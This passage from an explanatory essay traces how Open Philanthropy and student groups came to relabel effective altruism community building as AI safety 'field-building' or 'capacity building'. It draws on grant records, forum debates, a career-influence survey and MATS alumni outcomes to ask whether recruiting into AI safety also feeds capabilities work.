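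Other replies complicated Barnes's picture of longtermists hiding behind a more popular message. An AI safety researcher said they were not a longtermist and expected more non-longtermists to join. A researcher at Giving What We Can said that it had renamed its cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks" to include donors with different reasons for giving, partly because of Zabel's essay. Another commenter thought the earlier talk of existential risk had been more dishonest, because the speakers warned people that they and everyone they knew might die, but only took seriously the catastrophes that leave almost nobody alive. A commenter who had tested such messages pointed out that nobody had directly tested whether the new one was better for public relations.

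Two years later, Open Philanthropy openly gave public perception as a reason for another name change. Its *AI Program Update* (15 October 2025) explained that "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" would become "Navigating Transformative AI" partly because some people had mistaken the organisation for an opponent of AI or of technology in general. The new name was also meant to leave room for work on AI's benefits, though the vast majority of the grants would still go towards preventing catastrophe. Open Philanthropy told LessWrong readers that its views on losing control of AI had not changed. The 2025 explanation makes Barnes's guess about 2023 more plausible, though it doesn't prove him right.

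### What happened to the grants

Some of the apparent change was relabelling. Open Philanthropy moved old grants into the new category, including the 2019 grant for CEA's community building, which it had listed under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Open Philanthropy's page for that grant now describes the focus area as "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*, a copy of another grant record, has the new category but an older sentence about people "working to improve the long-run future". A search of the grants database for "capacity building" will therefore return grants made years before the team adopted the term.

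The new wording sometimes fits the grants poorly. Open Philanthropy describes a grant of $687,589 to the Global Challenges Project as support for "effective altruism (EA) community building", including a summer programme for leaders of EA groups, but files it under catastrophic risk reduction. Open Philanthropy also continued to fund effective altruism after the change. In May 2024 the renamed programme gave CEA $23,153,562, about thirteen times the 2019 grant, although two grants are too few to establish a trend.

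The calls for proposals changed more. In August 2022 Rose reported on an open call that had given out over $5 million in a year. His examples, chosen to show the variety, were an essay contest on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a magazine of ideas in and around effective altruism, a summer programme for young debaters, and translations of EA articles into Portuguese and Japanese. He was also already asking for AI safety projects.

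In 2024 Open Philanthropy replaced this call with two new ones. One was for building capacity to address risks from transformative AI, and its suggested projects included a retreat for law students, a conference for economists and a course to bring software engineers into information security. Applicants did not have to mention effective altruism, which is close to the recruiting that Zabel had asked for. Rose and Bergal announced the other call in *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, and it still covered effective altruism by name.

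The 2024 AI call was narrower than Dewey's "field building", which had included large grants to university research groups. Open Philanthropy was now unlikely to give a university lab general research funding under the call, though it might pay for a training programme or workshop that the lab hosted.

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, its programmes became funds that other donors could pay into. It split capacity building between two of these funds, one for AI and one for other work on catastrophic risks, but Gertler (2025) told effective altruists in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* that the team and its work had not changed. On Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* page, "capacity building" means growing the field of people who work on AI risk, while its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page puts support for the effective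 altruism movement under "field-building, coordination, and community support".

In March 2026 Asya Bergal, who works on the team, described its remit as roughly increasing the amount of talent working to prevent global catastrophes, and said it was now "mostly focused on AI". The team had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers on AI, and had given away over $150 million in 2025. Among its biggest grantees were MATS and BlueDot Impact, as well as CEA and 80,000 Hours.

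In 2022 Open Philanthropy had supported BlueDot Impact as part of effective altruism community growth, but had funded SERI MATS through its AI programme. By 2026 both were among the capacity-building team's largest grantees. CEA and 80,000 Hours had also been grantees under the old name, but 80,000 Hours had since shifted its focus to artificial general intelligence, so a renewed grant to it could pay for different work.

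## Does "AI safety field-building" name different work from EA community building?

An organiser who posts as kuhanj ran the effective altruism student group at Stanford and later helped set up an AI safety group at MIT. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where "CB" stands for community building, kuhanj argued that AI safety groups now generally did more good than effective altruism groups. Kuhanj assumed that reducing existential risk from AI was probably the best way to do good.

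At MIT, AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar amounts of outreach. The gap was wider still among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students with significant research experience or top results in international competitions took part in the AI safety programmes, compared with very few in the EA programmes. Graduate students and professors also engaged much more with the AI safety groups. kuhanj reported a similar pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon had also seen a lot of interest there, and said that few people attended both kinds of event.

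The two labels seem to attract different people, at least at universities with many computer scientists. The figures are much weaker evidence about results, because they come from one organiser's experience of about a year at a few universities and count applications rather than careers. kuhanj acknowledged the short record and small samples, and added that many of the people likely to have the most impact had joined effective altruism first and switched to AI later.

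The programmes differed less than their audiences. kuhanj thought a good AI safety programme would still teach students to set priorities, change course when the evidence changed, and separate existential risks from lesser ones, a distinction that leads naturally to moral philosophy. Effective altruists ran many of these programmes and had written much of the reading, so students would meet them and some would come to share their ideas. The AI safety groups had put less emphasis on truth-seeking, though, which kuhanj found slightly unnatural to bring up.

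Student groups also had a practical reason to use the AI safety label for work similar to EA community building. They were paying organisers and renting large venues, which looks odd for a charitable cause. kuhanj thought people would find such spending more acceptable if it was not done in the name of altruism, "even if the group has similar motivations to EA groups".

kuhanj did not distinguish between the terms either. The title refers to "field building", but the first sentence calls the same work "AI safety movement building", and so does the conclusion. Elsewhere in the post "CB" covers both kinds of group.

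### The case for EA groups

The same year, a member of CEA's groups team defended EA community building in *Why EA Community building*. The post doesn't mention kuhanj's. Its author welcomed the new groups, called their work "AI Safety community building", and agreed that the most straightforward way to get people to work on AI safety is to talk to them about it.

But EA groups had a longer record. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists and longtermists, 42% of respondents mentioned local groups. The question of how to do the most good had also attracted able people whom a course on AI would not have reached. The author's other reasons concerned values. If the risks from AI turned out differently than effective altruists expected, a network of people who cared about the movement's ideas would still exist. If the risks were real, the author wanted some of the people making the critical decisions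 to have thought hard about which catastrophes would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

An AI safety group could produce more researchers than an EA group and still not meet either need. This is the best case for a real difference between the two, but it depends on EA groups passing on values. The first commenter doubted that the post described community building at all. They said its activities seemed "more like recruiting and outreach", and thought effective altruism was already very aggressive at recruiting and mediocre at supporting people afterwards. Another commenter said a community also helps people who have already changed careers stick to their plans, especially if their colleagues have very different values.

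The AI safety groups' work is hard to tell apart from community building if that means recruiting, but it is different if community building means keeping people committed to shared values over a working life. The first commenter thought that effective altruists did the latter poorly. The CEA author's advice would have made EA groups look more like AI safety groups, with fewer social events and more fellowships and discussions. But the author worried that this could go too far, because a person's first retreat often has an unusually large effect on them.

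### Two fields

In September 2023 Tom Barnes, who later objected to Open Philanthropy's new language, proposed separating AI safety from effective altruism. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, he suggested that AI safety should grow among AI and machine-learning researchers, while effective altruism grew in other causes and as a movement in its own right. Ideally, effective altruism would then relate to AI safety as it does to global health or animal welfare. He called this rough speculation and said he was very uncertain.

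AI safety would have to become much more independent of effective altruism to be as separate from it as global health is. One commenter estimated that effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. That is about 0.6%, so a malaria specialist who leaves effective altruism still has an entire profession to work in. Another commenter pointed out that AI safety "grew up inside EA".

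Some of the separation was already happening. One commenter had met someone at the movement's 2023 London conference who had done an AI safety fellowship but hadn't known the conference would cover the subject. Another estimated that Britain's AI taskforce and related groups had hired a hundred people. But one commenter wanted more overlap, because people who had worked on animal welfare could ask what advanced AI would mean for other species, a question AI safety researchers had mostly ignored.

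### How people got into the field

Open Philanthropy collected some evidence about how closely the two were connected in a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and promising people early in their careers. It asked them an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

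| Influence | Share who listed it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global and EAGx, the movement's conferences | 12% | 38 |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk | 11% | 37 |
| SERI MATS | 2% | 6 |
| The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 2% | 5 |

Two of the three most common influences in the survey were run by effective altruists, and so, probably, were many of the university groups, though the survey put all university groups in one category. Bergal wrote that before 2023, many more of the people now doing valuable AI safety work came in through effective altruism than directly through AI safety, and that the direct route had since become more common.

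Two of the careers Bergal described show the difference. Ryan Kidd helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland during his physics PhD, decided after reading *The Precipice* that AI was the most pressing existential risk, took part in the SERI MATS pilot, and has helped lead MATS since late 2022. Effective altruism doesn't appear in Adam Kaufman's account, in which he joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students, met the head of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, at a retreat, and went to work there through MATS.

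The survey can't show which programmes work best. Open Philanthropy found its respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have made them more likely to think of projects Open Philanthropy funded. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. By then 80,000 Hours had been advising people for about a decade, but MATS ran its first programme only in the winter of 2021–22, so few people could have named it, and its six mentions might represent a large share of those who had taken part.

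People have also changed what they call these influences. Bergal reported that 60% of respondents had listed a "capacity-building" programme or organisation that the team was funding, most commonly university groups, 80,000 Hours and EA conferences. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide to careers in this work, appears to report the same result, but says that over 60% named a "fieldbuilding project". If it is the same result, "fieldbuilding" now includes EA conferences held before most people used the word that way. 80,000 Hours also lists its own career advice and podcast as examples of fieldbuilding.

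### How it looks from outside

Academics who studied AI safety from outside also concluded that community building and research reinforce each other. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argued that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In its account, members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

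If they are right, AI safety is a community whose members share moral convictions as well as a subject, and "field-building" is partly a name for how that community grows. But they chose to study forums, career services and prizes, many of which effective altruists set up. This approach could easily miss people who work on AI safety in university departments and never visit these forums. Their study is therefore better evidence of how this community works than of how much of the field belongs to it.

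Other academics have since described the field in similar terms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the field's path "heavily influenced" by effective altruism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats Ahmed and colleagues' warning that close networks and shared jargon could lead everyone to think alike, and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. A journalist makes a similar complaint in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, arguing that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and may have lost some of academia's strengths. In 2017, Dewey had planned to build much of the field inside university departments.

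### Does field-building supply the AI companies?

Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks of AI, and then takes a job at a technology company building large language models. Some people in AI safety think careers like this are a reason to doubt field-building as a whole. They worry that field-builders interest people in powerful AI, some of whom then do "capabilities" work, which makes AI systems more powerful and brings the danger closer.

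Kidd answered the objection for MATS in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). Most of its scholars were already graduate students in machine learning or related subjects and would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS paid much less than an internship at an AI company, and applicants had to know the arguments about AI risk. Kidd also estimated that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". Even if each group of scholars produced a few capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, the others would more than make up for them.

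In the discussion of kuhanj's post, people disagreed about how often this happened. One commenter guessed that university AI safety groups added about one unit of capabilities research for every 20 of safety research, because most of their members were already interested in AI. The commenter thought EA groups might, if anything, do more to introduce people to AI. kuhanj said so low a figure would be surprising. A commenter described people recruited through older efforts, rather than the recent university groups, who had gone into capabilities because they couldn't or wouldn't find a safety job. According to another reply, some recent graduates were applying for both kinds of job, and SERI MATS participants reportedly joked that they would have to work in capabilities if no safety job came up. On this account, the risk depends partly on whether there are enough safety jobs for the people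 who want them.

The argument resumed under Bergal's post in March 2026. One commenter illustrated the case for MATS with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sent 500 more people into each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from ten to one to seven to one, even though half of the new people went into capabilities research.

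This assumes that the ratio is what matters. If safety researchers mainly need time, adding 500 capabilities researchers could do harm even if the ratio improved. Another commenter doubted that safety work always makes AI safer. Methods that make today's models behave reliably may help companies build stronger ones without solving the problem of controlling a system much smarter than people.

A commenter from MATS now thought that one new safety researcher might offset about 100 typical capabilities researchers, though they said a ratio of ten "isn't crazy". That is at least ten times Kidd's 2023 estimate, and the commenter gave no calculation. The commenter also reported that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. If that is right, MATS does more harm than good only if a typical capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as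 a safety researcher does good. A critic who thinks that a few very able people can speed up AI a lot might believe the harm is that large.

The founding of AI companies raises a larger version of the same problem. One commenter wasn't sure whether DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should count as results of earlier efforts to get people to work on existential risk, but argued that they loosely could, and that those efforts had then probably done much more harm than good. Habryka, another commenter, thought it plausible that the overall effect was negative, but said that anyone who counted the companies as a harm also had to count the benefits, such as having a group of people known to have worried about AI for a long time, to whom others could turn for advice. Another reply was that without the movement the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them, and that so many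 people now wanted to build AI for other reasons that new recruiting could hardly speed it up much.

The answer depends on when the companies would have started without the movement, which nobody in the exchange tried to estimate. Habryka thought some programmes were predictably very good and others very bad, depending largely on whether they helped people understand what was going on or sent them into places that rewarded them for building more powerful AI.

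### Where MATS alumni work

MATS has published more than most programmes about what happens to its participants. For its 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) answered. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS later listed two more people working on capabilities who had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three were at Anthropic, at least one on the team that does the first and largest stage of a model's training. The other described working on startups meant to boost AI safety, so the three did not agree on what counted as capabilities work.

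More recent figures are similar. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that MATS has had 446 fellows so far, that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. Another MATS announcement for the same round applies those percentages only to alumni who graduated before 2025.

These percentages won't settle the argument about AI companies, because MATS counts a job on a safety team at Anthropic as a success and its critics could count it as a loss. In every cohort listed in a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, at least half of the respondents were connected with a leading AI company and more than 80% with an AI safety organisation, so many fell into both categories. The cohorts had between four and 20 respondents, all self-selected, and a summary below the survey's table gives lower figures for safety organisations.

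They also don't show how many of these people would be working on safety without MATS. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. In MATS's survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay, and Thomas-Walters thought such people were the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Kidd's 2023 defence has the same problem. Most of his applicants came from AI safety and EA communities, which makes them less likely to want capabilities jobs but more likely to have ended up in safety without his help.

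The value of recruiting someone also depends on who else would have filled the job. Suppose Ben, Ana's recruit, takes a job at a safety organisation that would otherwise have hired Carla, who is just as good. The organisation does no more work than it would have done without Ben, so his career change benefits the field only if Carla finds other useful work in it. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this.

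Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have been hired without it, though he said many of its alumni would not have been. When another commenter suggested choosing at random among the best applicants, MATS objected that AGI might be only a few years away and that it could not risk taking weaker fellows. Thomas-Walters had proposed a method that would not require random selection, since MATS and the other programmes already have scores for the people they narrowly rejected and could look up where those people work now.
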